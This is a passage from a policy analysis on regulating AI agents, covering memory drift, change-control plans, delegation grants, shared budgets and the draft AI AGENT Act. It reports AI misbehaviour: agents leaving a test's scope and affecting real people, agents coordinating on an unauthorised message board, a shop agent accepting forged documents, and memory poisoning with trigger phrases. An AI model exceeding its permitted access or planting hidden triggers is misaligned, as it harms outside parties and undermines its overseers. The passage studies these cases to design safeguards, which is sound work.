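A recruitment agent with a memory could easily become biased against small colleges. Suppose that 10% of new employees leave within six months, wherever they studied, and that the agent stops shortlisting graduates of any college where more than a quarter of past recruits left early. If the firm has hired two people from a small college, there is a 19% chance that at least one left early, which is enough to exclude the college. For a large college with 20 past recruits, the chance of exclusion is only about 1%. If the firm has hired two people from each of 50 small colleges, the agent would exclude about nine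 or ten of those colleges by chance.

The exclusions then become permanent. The firm hires nobody else from those colleges, so the agent never gets data that would correct its assessment of them. More experience doesn't help, because the agent's decisions determine what data it gets.

The provider could require a minimum number of cases before a pattern affects a decision, make old observations expire, or have the agent occasionally shortlist suitable candidates from excluded groups. The last option gives the agent fresh evidence but may use up some of the firm's interviews. Checking outcomes would also help, because a simple chart would show the fall in shortlisted graduates from small colleges even if every ranking had a plausible explanation.

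The words "as far as possible" give a regulator little to measure. A more precise duty would require the provider to identify which of the agent's decisions affect the evidence it later learns from, and to test what happens over, say, 1,000 simulated decisions.

### The FDA's plans for future changes

US medical-device regulation has a more developed way of approving changes before they happen. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan that a manufacturer submits when applying to market an AI-enabled device. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each.

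The methods section is the most useful part for someone drafting rules on agents. In an earlier edition of its guidance, the FDA divided this section into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The manufacturer must be able to trace each planned change to the methods that apply to it.

For example, the maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require a test on 2,000 scans that the model has never seen, and allow the update only if the model still detects at least 95% of strokes. It could also say how the maker will inform hospitals and when it will return to the old version. (These figures are invented.)

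The FDA keeps such plans narrow, expecting a "limited number" of specifically described changes (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025). The manufacturer must follow the plan exactly, according to a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (*FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices*, 2025). A change outside the plan, or a departure from its methods, needs a new submission.

The EU exemption in Article 43(4) follows the same basic idea but usually involves weaker scrutiny. The US regulator reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, while in the EU the provider of a recruitment agent both writes and assesses the plan.

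An FDA-style plan would suit agents with narrow tasks and answers that someone can check. For example, the provider of an agent that reads invoices knows that suppliers will introduce new layouts. It can plan to add support for them, test each update on 1,000 invoices with known totals, and release the update only if the agent misreads no more than two. It could plan similarly for new languages or a new accounting system.

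The purchasing agent is a much worse fit. Its provider can't list the changes in advance, because they depend on what happens to each customer. Many of its decisions have no correct answer to test against. The plan also assumes the manufacturer finishes an update and tests it before release, but the purchasing agent can write a note at 10:00 and act on it at 10:05. A provider with 5,000 customers soon has 5,000 different versions of the agent, and it has fully tested none of them.

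For such an agent, a plan could specify limits on behaviour instead of a list of changes. For example, it could require that, whatever the agent learns, it contacts only approved suppliers, never changes its own spending cap, and sends small suppliers at least a set share of its requests for quotes. The provider can test whether the agent stays within these limits without knowing what is in its notes. But the limits will not cover harms that nobody thought of, so a regulator that accepted such a plan would be approving much less than the FDA does for a stroke detector.

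### Evidence on drift and corrupted memory

There is much less evidence on how quickly agents drift in ordinary use than on how to corrupt their memory. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath that proposes an Agent Stability Index for systems of several agents. The study distinguishes semantic drift (gradual departure from the original aim), coordination drift (agents ceasing to work together properly) and behavioural drift (unintended strategies emerging). It found that degradation is measurable but not linear. If so, a firm can infer rather little about an agent's fourth month from three stable ones, and a fixed annual review could come far too late.

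Nannini and colleagues also report that researchers have almost no validated instruments for evaluating agents. Tools return different results from one run to the next, the agents themselves vary, and studies are hard to reproduce. Legislators would therefore find it difficult to choose a drift limit from published research. A firm can more easily measure how much its own agent has changed since release, because that doesn't require a universal scale.

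Experiments on corrupted memory are more worrying. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen and colleagues attacked three research agents, one for driving, one for answering questions and one for handling health records. They planted malicious examples that made up less than 0.1% of the material each agent retrieved from. When a request contained a trigger phrase the attackers had chosen, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. Performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%.

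In a memory of 5,000 notes, 0.1% is five notes. The success rate may not carry over to a current product, because the agents used models that are now old and the attackers could write to the memory directly, which a supplier sending a quote normally can't do. The small effect on ordinary requests matters more for someone writing rules, because a firm that tested only the agent's average performance would probably have noticed nothing.

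A firm has to monitor an agent's behaviour to find gradual drift and also control what enters its memory to keep out planted notes, since neither measure is a good substitute for the other.

### Controls on what an agent learns

Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versioned snapshots of an agent's state at set intervals, including its available tools, its memory and the policies that apply to it. A firm can then run the same tasks with, for example, the January and June snapshots and compare the results. Without snapshots, the firm can't easily tell whether an odd decision comes from something the agent learned or from the ordinary randomness of a language model. It should run each task several times with each snapshot, because a single pair of runs can differ by chance.

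The snapshot also has to record the model version. Because the snapshot is of limited use once the provider has withdrawn that model, providers should keep old versions available for testing for some time after replacing them.

Limits on what the agent may write to memory prevent some problems. The purchasing agent could save "order 4127 arrived seven days late" but would need a person's approval to save "avoid small suppliers", because the second note is a policy. Software can partly enforce this by giving the agent a form with fields for the supplier, date and event but none for general instructions. Each note should record where its information came from. The agent should never save text from a supplier's email as an instruction, because the email could contain a prompt injection.

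Under these limits, an agent can't save general lessons, including some of the most useful ones, so it will repeat its mistakes. The limits also don't keep out false facts. A competitor's false claim that a rival supplier is always late would still fit the form.

Setting an expiry date for each note in an agent's memory limits how long a bad note can do damage. If the agent writes 20 notes a week and each lasts 26 weeks, its memory levels off at 520 notes, which a person could read in a day or so. But an agent that keeps writing new notes based on old ones can preserve an error indefinitely. A note derived from others should therefore expire when the oldest of them does, unless the agent has new evidence. People should be able to renew notes they want to keep, such as a record of a supplier's fraud.

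Data protection law also supports expiry. Nannini and colleagues describe February 2026 guidance in which the Spanish data protection authority flags persistent memory as a high risk. The authority wants agents' memory kept separate for different users and purposes, with strict retention periods and a way to erase a person's data. But if a sales representative asks the firm to delete her details and the firm removes them only from the live memory, they will return the next time someone restores an old snapshot. The firm has to delete them from its snapshots as well, or store personal details separately and refer to them in the notes.

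Some changes should take effect only after they pass a test. The agent could put proposed changes to its procedures in a holding area, and once a week the firm's software could run a set of standard tasks with and without them. If the changes make the agent exceed its limits or favour certain suppliers, the firm should not apply them. Updated weights should always be tested this way. Simple facts, such as a new delivery address, can take effect at once, because testing them would be excessive and the agent may need them the same afternoon.

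If something still goes wrong, the firm can roll the agent back to an earlier snapshot. This is quick, but it discards anything useful the agent has learned since. Removing only the faulty note is more precise, if the software has recorded which later notes relied on it. The scarcity of research on rollback suggests that few systems keep such records. When the agent has learned through changes to its weights, there is usually no practical way to remove one lesson, so the firm has to return to the previous version.

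The controls suit different types of learning:

| Control | Memory | Skills and instructions | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | Needed to compare behaviour over time | Needed, and easy because most are files | The provider keeps each version |
| Limits on writing | Facts allowed, policies need approval | Approval for any change to procedure | The provider controls the training data |
| Expiry | Useful for most notes | Periodic review is better | Not practical for single lessons |
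| Test before effect | For general lessons | Always | Always |
| Rollback | By note if the software tracks sources, otherwise by snapshot | By file | By whole version |

A duty that combines them might read:

> If a covered agent keeps memory, instructions or changes to its model from one task to the next, the deployer must save a dated copy of its memory and instructions at least every [seven] days and be able to restore it. The agent may not change its own permissions, limits or safety instructions. A change to its procedures or model weights may take effect only after passing tests chosen in advance. At least every [three] months, the deployer must compare the agent's behaviour with its behaviour at release, using enough runs to have a [90]% chance of detecting a doubling in out-of-scope actions. If the comparison raises an alarm, the deployer must restore an earlier copy or restrict the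 agent until it finds the cause. The provider must supply the necessary tools and tests, and must keep each model version available for testing for [180] days after replacing it.

The deployer has to compare the agent's current behaviour with its behaviour at release. If the deployer compared each period only with the one before, the rate of out-of-scope actions could rise by a tenth of a percentage point each time and never raise an alarm, even after doubling.

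### How many runs it takes to detect drift

Suppose that when the firm bought the purchasing agent, 1% of its runs included an out-of-scope action, such as emailing an unapproved supplier. The true rate has now risen to 2%. The firm checks 500 runs and counts how many include such an action.

The firm would expect five cases at the old rate and ten at the new one, but the actual count could be higher or lower by chance. If the firm sets its alarm at nine cases, it has about a two-thirds chance of catching the rise. If the rate hasn't changed, the chance of a false alarm is roughly 7%. Setting the alarm lower would catch more real rises but also produce more false alarms.

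Checking more runs improves both figures. With 2,000 runs, the firm would expect 20 cases at the old rate and 40 at the new one, a much larger gap than chance usually produces.

| Runs checked | Cases expected at 1% | Cases expected at 2% | Alarm set at | Chance of catching the rise | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 10 | 9 | About 67% | About 7% |
| 1,300 | 13 | 26 | 20 | About 90% | About 4% |
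| 2,000 | 20 | 40 | 29 | About 97% | About 3% |

Meeting the 90% figure in the draft duty therefore requires checking about 1,300 runs. At two minutes each, a person would need about 43 hours per comparison. Software can do most of this checking when "out of scope" has a precise meaning, because it only has to compare each tool call with a list of what the task allows.

The firm could instead check 500 runs every week. Over four weeks, this would have about a 99% chance of catching the rise at least once, but also about a 24% chance of raising at least one false alarm if nothing had changed. People soon start to ignore an alarm like that. The firm would do better to use the weekly count as a prompt to look more closely, and to reserve a formal reassessment for the larger sample.

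These calculations assume the runs are independent. If one forwarded email causes thirty duplicate orders, the firm should count them as one case, or a single fault will look like a general decline.

Counting cases is also a poor way to find planted notes. If a trigger phrase appears in one run in 1,000, a sample of 500 has only a 39% chance of including it, and one case is far short of the nine needed to trigger the alarm. The count doesn't reveal a drift away from small suppliers either, so the firm also needs to track where its orders go.

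At ten orders a week, the bakery that uses an agent to reorder flour would need two and a half years to collect 1,300 runs. Pooling results from all 5,000 of its provider's customers would hide a serious failure in one bakery's agent, because that failure would barely change the average. The provider can instead build a set of simulated orders and run each customer's agent on them overnight in a test environment, using a copy of that customer's memory. However, the simulated orders may not include whatever caused the bakery's agent to learn the wrong behavior.

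## Regulating delegation to other agents

Spending caps, approval gates and memory tests each apply to a single agent. When the purchasing agent delegates part of a job to a sub-agent, those controls don't necessarily apply to the sub-agent. Drafters therefore also need rules for delegation and for how much a group of agents can do together.

### Following an order down the chain

Suppose an employee asks a purchasing agent for forty desk chairs by the end of the month, for at most $9,000, in a fabric that meets the building's fire rules. The purchasing agent asks a sub-agent to collect quotes, and the sub-agent gets help from a price-comparison agent that another company runs.

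Delegation may give a sub-agent more authority than it needs. The easiest way to get a sub-agent working is to share the purchasing agent's login, which lets a sub-agent that only needs prices place orders too. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, discusses the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks a program that holds valid credentials into misusing them. An outsider could do this to the sub-agent with a forged quote.

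Agents can also drop conditions when they pass on a task. The purchasing agent might shorten the request to "forty desk chairs, under $9,000, by the 31st", leaving out the fire rules. The comparison agent could then follow its instructions exactly and recommend chairs that break those rules. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving a given condition, the condition has about an 86% chance of surviving three handovers.

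Tomašev and colleagues use "zone of indifference", a term from research on human organisations, to mean the range of instructions that an agent carries out without questioning them. They warn that in a long chain, each agent can become an "unthinking router" that passes a small misunderstanding to the next. They want agents to query ambiguous requests or ask a person. That would help, but the comparison agent never saw the condition, so it has no reason to find "forty desk chairs" ambiguous.

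An order passed from one agent to another may reach the supplier with only the name of the firm's general account on it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent is acting for, and whether that person has permitted the action. In their example, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as having a doctor's abilities and gives it a file that includes a video assessment. The agent can only process text, so it bases its diagnosis on part of the file, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat it adds.

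The outside agent may also be dishonest, or an impostor. In another of South and colleagues' examples, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settle a claim, and a malicious agent could pose as the hospital's and submit false claims. Checking identities would expose the impostor, but not a genuine price-comparison agent that favours suppliers who pay it commission.

### A signed grant

South and colleagues propose a way to pass authority to an agent that builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. These are widely used protocols for signing in to websites and for letting one online service use an account at another. For the chair order, it would work roughly like this:

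1. The employee signs in to an identity service, which issues a digital token confirming who she is.
2. The firm registers the purchasing agent with the same service, and the agent gets a token of its own.
3. The employee signs a delegation token, or grant, that refers to both. It states the task, the limits, when the grant expires and where to check whether she has withdrawn it.
4. The supplier's software checks the signature, the limits and the grant's current status before it accepts the order.

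Changing the limit from $9,000 to $90,000 would invalidate the signature. The supplier also no longer has to guess from the agent's behaviour or email address whether it has permission.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a similar credential, which has a start and end time and can be revoked early. The paper separates delegation, which gives an agent a temporary right to act, from ownership, which ties the agent to the human responsible for it. A drafter should keep the two apart, because someone still has to answer for the agent after the employee's grant ends.

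A grant works best when ordinary software can enforce its limits. South and colleagues argue that natural-language instructions aren't reliable enough for this, because a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. They suggest having a language model translate the user's wishes into a structured list of permitted resources, which the user then checks. They acknowledge that users may miss errors in the list, and that an attacker could try to manipulate the model into writing broader permissions than the user intended.

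Single-use grants would have prevented the thirty duplicate chair orders. If the employee had signed one grant for forty chairs, thirty forwarded copies of her email would have produced only one valid order. But this works only if the firm stops giving the agent standing authority to buy chairs, and then employees have to sign a grant for each purchase. A monthly grant with a cap would be less irritating for toner and paper.

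### Grants that can only shrink

The purchasing agent needs to be able to issue grants to its sub-agents, but none that exceeds its own. Tomašev and colleagues call this privilege attenuation. When an agent passes on a task, it should pass on only the access that the task requires. For a grant that one agent issues to another, this gives four conditions:

- permitted actions: a subset of those in the issuer's own grant
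- spending limit: no higher than the issuer's
- expiry: no later than the issuer's
- further handovers allowed: at least one fewer than the issuer's

The quote-collecting sub-agent might have permission to read supplier catalogues and request prices until Friday, but not to spend money. If a dishonest supplier takes control of it, the supplier gains very little.

The service handling the request has to receive the whole chain of grants, back to the one the employee signed. If it received only the last grant, an agent could issue a sub-agent a grant for $50,000, and the supplier could not tell that the agent never had that much authority itself.

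An agent that can do a task may not be good at judging who else should do it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest separate permissions for what an agent may grant to others. An agent that can't judge whether another is trustworthy might have to consult an outside verifier before it hands over any authority. For a purchasing department, a list of approved outside agents would probably be enough.

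A grant can satisfy all four rules and still omit the fire-safety condition. South and colleagues describe a useful check in which a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies with its precise interpretation of what it may do, such as read two named columns of one dataset, and the user or the first agent approves it. But this check would miss the omission if the purchasing agent compared the sub-agent's interpretation with its own shortened instructions, because the two would match. The grant should therefore include the employee's original request, word for word, so that each agent can check its instructions against it.

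### Checks by suppliers and outside companies

South and colleagues admit that some of these limits work only if outsiders enforce them. A small furniture maker that takes orders by email, for example, will not check the agent's grants. The firm should have its own payment service check those grants, so that an order outside the limits fails even if the supplier accepts it.

Larger suppliers have a different problem because several companies have each designed their own way to prove an agent's authority. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists payment and checkout protocols from Google, from OpenAI and Stripe, and from Visa. In Google's protocol, the user signs an authorisation tied to the contents of a particular transaction. A supplier might reasonably decide not to support any of these formats if it had to support them all.

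Official standards could fix this, and in February 2026 NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative and asked for comments on how existing identity and authorisation standards could apply to agents. Legislators who write a particular protocol into law before that work is settled may have to replace it within a few years, so it is safer for the law to specify what a grant of authority must show.

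The checks can also harm privacy. In South and colleagues' main design, the company running the identity service sees every check, so it can work out which services a person's agents use. Verifiable credentials could be used instead. They reveal only the facts needed for each transaction, but take more work to run on a large scale.

The firm also has trouble seeing what happens further down the chain. It may have a contract with the price-comparison company but not with that company's suppliers, whose names the company may want to keep secret. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent monitor the one it hired and send a signed report up the chain. The firm still has to trust the comparison company's monitoring, because a signature shows who wrote a report but not whether it is accurate. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a third party could certify that monitoring.

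### Revoking the whole chain

When each grant refers to the one above it, the employee can stop every sub-agent by withdrawing her own grant. The supplier's software then detects that a grant in the chain is no longer valid and refuses the order. Nobody has to know how many sub-agents exist or where they run. Tomašev and colleagues also want grants to be withdrawn automatically when monitoring software detects suspicious behaviour.

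Revocation takes effect quickly if the supplier's software checks a grant's status before every transaction, but the check fails if the status service is down. Alternatively, grants can be very short-lived, with software renewing them for as long as the employee's permission lasts. If each grant lasts ten minutes and none can outlast the one above it, every sub-agent loses its authority within ten minutes of revocation. If grants could outlast the ones above them, each agent could issue a new ten-minute grant just before its own expired, and a sub-agent three levels down could keep buying for up to forty minutes after revocation.

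Revoking a grant doesn't affect passwords, so one that an agent shared with a sub-agent keeps working until someone changes it.

### When each agent keeps to its limit and the group does not

Suppose an agent with a €500 budget starts three sub-agents, each of those starts three more, and each of those starts another three. There are now 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 sub-agents. If each may spend €500, together they may spend €19,500, in addition to the first agent's €500. No agent has exceeded its limit, and every grant follows the rule that a limit may not grow.

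In general, if each agent starts *b* sub-agents over *d* levels, the number of sub-agents is

*b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*

A fourth level would bring the total to 120 sub-agents and €60,000. Any per-agent cap on a countable action multiplies in the same way. If each of the 39 sub-agents may email five suppliers a day, the firm may send 195 emails a day.

A shared budget prevents this by keeping one running total for the whole task. Before buying anything, a sub-agent asks the budget software to reserve the price. If enough remains, the software deducts the amount before allowing the purchase. If the purchase falls through, the software returns the money to the budget.

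The budget check and the deduction have to happen in one step, or two sub-agents could each see that €300 remains and each spend it. *Provable Authority* proposes a protocol that does this by reserving room under both the per-transaction limit and the total limit before it issues a single-use credential.

A shared budget has drawbacks. Every purchase has to wait for the budget software, and if it fails, all buying stops. Reservations also tie up money. If three sub-agents each try to reserve €200 for alternative versions of the same item, the software will refuse one of them, even though the firm wants only one item. Short expiry times help by releasing unused money sooner. If an outside company's agent has no connection to the firm's budget software, the firm can give it a fixed share, say €100, and deduct that from the total immediately.

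A depth limit restricts how many times agents can pass a task on. *Overlaying Governance* lists chains with a fixed maximum length as one type of delegation. With a limit of one handover, the example has three sub-agents instead of 39. There are fewer handovers where conditions can get lost, and a person investigating a mistake has less to read.

| Arrangement | Sub-agents | Most they can spend | Main drawback |
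|---|---|---|---|
| €500 each, three levels | 39 | €19,500 | The exposure |
| €500 each, one level | 3 | €1,500 | Sub-agents can't get specialist help |
| Equal fixed shares of €500, three levels | 39 | €500 | Under €13 each, too little for most purchases |
| Shared €500 budget, three levels | 39 | €500 | Purchases depend on the budget software |
| Shared €500 budget, one level | 3 | €500 | No specialist help, and the same dependence |

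A depth limit alone is a weak control on spending, because an agent could start 100 sub-agents directly and expose the firm to €50,000 in spending. The limit can also make the work worse, because a sub-agent that needs a customs specialist must either work without one or ask the first agent to start one. Tomašev and colleagues note that a central agent can become a bottleneck and a single point of failure.

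The shared budget is clearly the better way to control spending, and the depth limit adds little to it. The depth limit is worth its drawbacks mainly when the instructions are complicated or the task involves sensitive data.

### Evidence from groups of agents

Most evidence on failures among interacting agents comes from a few well-documented cases, and delegation controls would have helped in some of them. In Project Vend, the shop agent accepted forged board documents that suspended its AI "CEO". Requiring a signed instruction from a named person to change the CEO's powers would have stopped this. It would not have stopped the CEO from regularly approving lenient treatment for customers, which was a poor use of authority it already had.

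In the July 2026 incident, there was no chain of delegation to trace, because the agents were working on separate tasks. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, METR found that they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on their unauthorised message board. The agent that posted "GO" had no authority to pass on, so a signature check would have rejected its message. But that check doesn't stop an agent that breaks into a system without presenting a grant, so firms also have to restrict which agents can communicate, whatever their grants allow.

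Larger groups also give errors more chances to occur. If each of 39 sub-agents independently has a 1% chance of a serious mistake on a job, the chance of at least one is about 32%. Agents that run on the same model probably tend to fail together, so fewer jobs would have mistakes, but each of those jobs might have many identical ones.

Finding the source of a mistake can be hard. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) cites a finding that when agents interact, "undesirable outcomes cannot be traced back to responsible agents". Signed grants would show which agent had the authority to place an order, but not which of several agents introduced the mistake.

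Tomašev and colleagues expect further problems in markets where agents hire one another. A task might be passed repeatedly between barely qualified agents, or one failure might trigger many reassignments. They suggest waiting periods and rising fees for frequent reassignment. They would let software reassign a failed task automatically if its effects are reversible, but require it to stop or alert a person if the task is critical and irreversible. These precautions are sensible, but they rest largely on reasoning and comparisons with human organisations. Nobody seems to have good figures on how often handovers between commercial agents go wrong, so legislators would have to guess whether to set a limit of two handovers or four.

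### What agency law says about sub-agents

Courts have long dealt with people who pass on authority that someone else gave them. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, allows an agent to appoint a sub-agent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. The agent is then responsible to the principal (the person the agent acts for) for what the sub-agent does. If a firm's human buyer hires an assistant who orders the wrong chairs, the buyer is responsible to the firm for the mistake.

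This works badly when the buyer is software, because it has no money and nobody can sue it. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so the purchasing agent isn't legally an agent. A court would probably regard the firm's 39 sub-agents as parts of one tool. The firm would then have trouble escaping an order by arguing that the purchasing agent had no authority to start the sub-agent that placed the order.

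The price-comparison agent is different because a separate company runs it, and that company can owe duties and pay damages. Whether it owes duties to the firm depends on whether the firm allowed its software to engage other companies, which most firms have probably never considered.

The doctrine of apparent authority protects the supplier. South and colleagues explain that it can bind a principal to an act that a reasonable outsider believes the agent may perform, even if the principal never permitted it. They think it is uncertain how courts will apply such doctrines to autonomous systems, but expect firms to remain liable in many cases. Air Canada lost when it argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer.

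If signed grants become common, a supplier that ignores one will find it harder to claim that it reasonably believed a sub-agent could spend $50,000. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, has a similar rule. If two parties agree on a procedure for catching errors and one doesn't follow it, the other may be able to avoid the effects of an error that the procedure would have caught. A firm could therefore agree with its suppliers that they will check each order's grant and reject repeats. A supplier that skipped the check and shipped 1,200 chairs might then have to take most of them back.

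### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is the most detailed US proposal on passing authority to agents. His office released it as a discussion draft on 29 June and asked for comments (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026). He introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as still pending there. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

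The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a June draft bill from Senator Mark Warner's office, is mainly about competition. It would let users of any online platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers choose an outside agent to shop, post and manage their accounts there. The platform would have to give the agent access on the same terms as the user. The draft calls such software a "custodial user agent" and would require the user's permission to be documented, limited in scope and revocable.

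The draft would therefore cover the purchasing agent only when it buys through a very large marketplace, if even then, and does not cover an order sent directly to a furniture maker.

The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes the duties that covered agents would owe their users as "fiduciary-like", or similar to those a lawyer or trustee owes a client. An agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records for the user. It could use the user's data only to provide the service, which rules out profiling and targeted advertising. The summary suggests that providers could earn money from user fees or sales commissions as long as the user's interests come first.

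No contract or consent form could waive these duties. This matters because most people would agree to almost anything in an agent's terms of service.

The draft places the duties on the agent itself, which can't pay a fine. Its provider must take reasonable measures to ensure that the agent complies, and a "pattern or practice" of violations counts against the provider. The draft is less clear about who is responsible for a single expensive breach if the provider had taken reasonable measures.

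### Registration and certification

Before an agent could use a platform's interface, its provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC could let providers register by declaring that they meet its terms. The FTC or a certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't require the agent to wait for the result, so a dishonest provider might have access to people's accounts for six months based only on its own declaration.

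The FTC could recognise independent certification bodies that publish standards and periodically assess agents against them. A certified agent would be presumed to comply, though the FTC could rebut that presumption with evidence. A certification body would not be allowed to get most of its revenue from any single provider or platform, but it could still get a third from each of three providers, which would give it good reason to please all three.

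The FTC could remove a provider from the register if its agents breached their duties. Platforms could shut out agents that are unregistered, repeatedly help with fraud or no longer have the user's consent. They could also refuse access on security grounds, but would have to report the refusal to the FTC, and the agent's provider could appeal. In setting fines, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation.

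The draft also defines "provider" to include people who run an agent only for their own use. A hobbyist whose homemade agent orders groceries from a large retailer would apparently have to register with a federal agency. Drafters who borrow from this bill should exempt such people or give them a much simpler form.

NIST would have 180 days to identify open standards for delegation, or write them if none exist. The standards would have to cover limited grants that can be revoked in real time, checks on an agent's identity and registration, and auditable records. South and colleagues propose a similar design.

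### The ban on passing authority on

Under the June draft, an agent needs its user's express, specific and revocable permission to transfer any authority from the user to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity". Whoever receives the authority must owe the user the same duties, including the duty to get permission, so the user must consent again to each further transfer to an outsider. Because the rule covers any "entity", it would presumably also apply when an agent hires a human freelancer.

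The ban addresses the price-comparison agent well. The purchasing agent could not let it buy anything on a covered platform until the user had agreed to the specific company behind it, and that company would owe the user loyalty.

On the most natural reading, the ban applies only to systems that someone other than the provider operates. A provider could therefore start all 39 sub-agents on its own servers without asking the user, and expose the user to €19,500 in spending. The other duties would still apply, and spending 39 times the user's budget would surely breach the user's reasonable expectations. But the user could make that argument only after the money was spent, whereas a shared budget would have prevented the overspending.

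The wording is also ambiguous, because "operated by another entity" might modify only "artificial intelligence system". In that case, passing authority to any other agent would require consent, even within one company. The office's summary omits the phrase and describes a ban on all transfers without consent. A court could have to decide whether every internal sub-agent needs the user's permission, a requirement that would make many current products unworkable.

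A system's operator can be hard to identify. A shopping agent might run on one company's model in a second company's data centre, under a third company's brand. If "another entity" excludes companies in the same group, a large platform could pass users' authority freely among dozens of subsidiaries. If it includes them, an ordinary corporate restructuring could require millions of new consents.

The draft also needs to define "specific", because a provider might list 200 partner companies on one screen with a single button to approve them all. Asking separately for each transfer would follow the draft more closely, but Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission requests, and shoppers would probably be no more careful. Asking for consent for each company and type of task, with an expiry date, seems a reasonable compromise.

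### Criticisms of the bill

Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, argues that the technology to meet the bill's requirements doesn't exist yet. The requirements depend on reliable records of what an agent did and why, a dependable way for users to withdraw consent, and better security than anyone now offers. An agent's written reasoning, for example, is not a reliable account of why it acted. She doesn't consider this a fatal flaw, because a law can push companies to develop what it requires if capable institutions support it.

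She doubts that the FTC is still such an institution. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. A politicised agency would be tempted to control a register that determines which agents may reach most American consumers.

Loyalty is also hard to define. Goodman cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who found that applying a human agent's duty of loyalty to AI would require new mechanisms in both the design and regulation of agents. Shoppers care about price, quality, status and ethics, which often conflict, and an agent may have to infer which matters most that day. If it guesses wrong and picks the provider's own brand, an honest mistake can look identical to self-dealing. A regulator could sometimes tell the two apart by examining thousands of purchases, since honest mistakes shouldn't consistently favour the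 provider.

The most serious gap is in liability. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't say when an agent legally binds its user, or who pays when an authenticated agent goes beyond its instructions. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one at three times the expected price, the loss could fall on the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider. The draft sets up a working group on losses from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes, but the group's task is to protect businesses and the government, with no mention of users. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley plans a separate bill to make technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents, but an overpriced booking would not count as an attack.

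### Wording for handovers

The AI AGENT Act regulates transfers to outsiders and largely ignores what happens within a group of agents. A clause for deployers could cover both:

> An agent may pass on only authority that it holds and that the receiving agent's task requires. Each grant must identify the person who gave the original authority, include that person's instructions unaltered, state its limits in a form that software can enforce, and expire no later than the grant it derives from. Spending, messages and other countable actions by all agents working on a task must count toward the same limits. Agents may not pass a task on more than [two] times, or use more than [ten] sub-agents for it, unless a person approves. An agent may pass authority to a system run by another company only if the deployer has approved that company for that type of task within the past [year]. When a grant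 is withdrawn, every grant that derives from it must end within [ten] minutes.

An inspector could test most of these rules in an afternoon. The inspector would give an agent a small budget and a task it is likely to delegate in part, then withdraw its authority halfway through and time how long its sub-agents can still act.

Including the original instructions creates a privacy problem, since an employee's email may contain information that an outside company shouldn't see. The deployer could send outsiders only the conditions that apply to their part of the job, as long as a person or a program checks that none is missing.

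Providers may also try to avoid having sub-agents counted by describing them as parallel parts of a single agent. The shared spending limit would still apply, because it covers the whole task however many agents the provider reports. But the limit on handovers would be weakened, so the regulator should count a handover whenever one running model writes instructions for another.

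## Regulating access to tools, data and credentials

An agent can delegate only the access it has, so the tools a firm connects to its first agent limit the damage that the whole chain can do. If the purchasing agent can only read catalogues and quotes, a forged quote can at worst make it recommend the wrong chairs. If the same model also has the ordering login, that quote can cost the firm $9,000. If the login can change suppliers' bank details, a fraudster could divert every payment the firm makes.

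### Why an instruction is weaker than a permission

A firm can tell an agent not to use a resource, or it can block the agent's access to it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the three break-ins that the company disclosed in July and a fourth that it found later. The instructions had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. No software enforced the isolation that the instructions described. The instructions may even have made things worse, because a model that mistakes real systems for a simulation has less reason to be careful.

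In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately switched on internet access for a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Internet access is no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests. These models ran without their usual safeguards, so released products may behave better, but a model can't affect outsiders if it has no connection to them, however badly it behaves.

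A permission enforced outside the model, like a spending cap in the payment system, works whatever the model outputs. If the purchasing agent's login is not allowed to change suppliers' bank details, the ordering system rejects the change. Nannini and colleagues argue that any cybersecurity standard written for Article 15 of the EU AI Act must treat the privileges of tool-using systems this way, as part of the system's architecture.

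### Prompt injection

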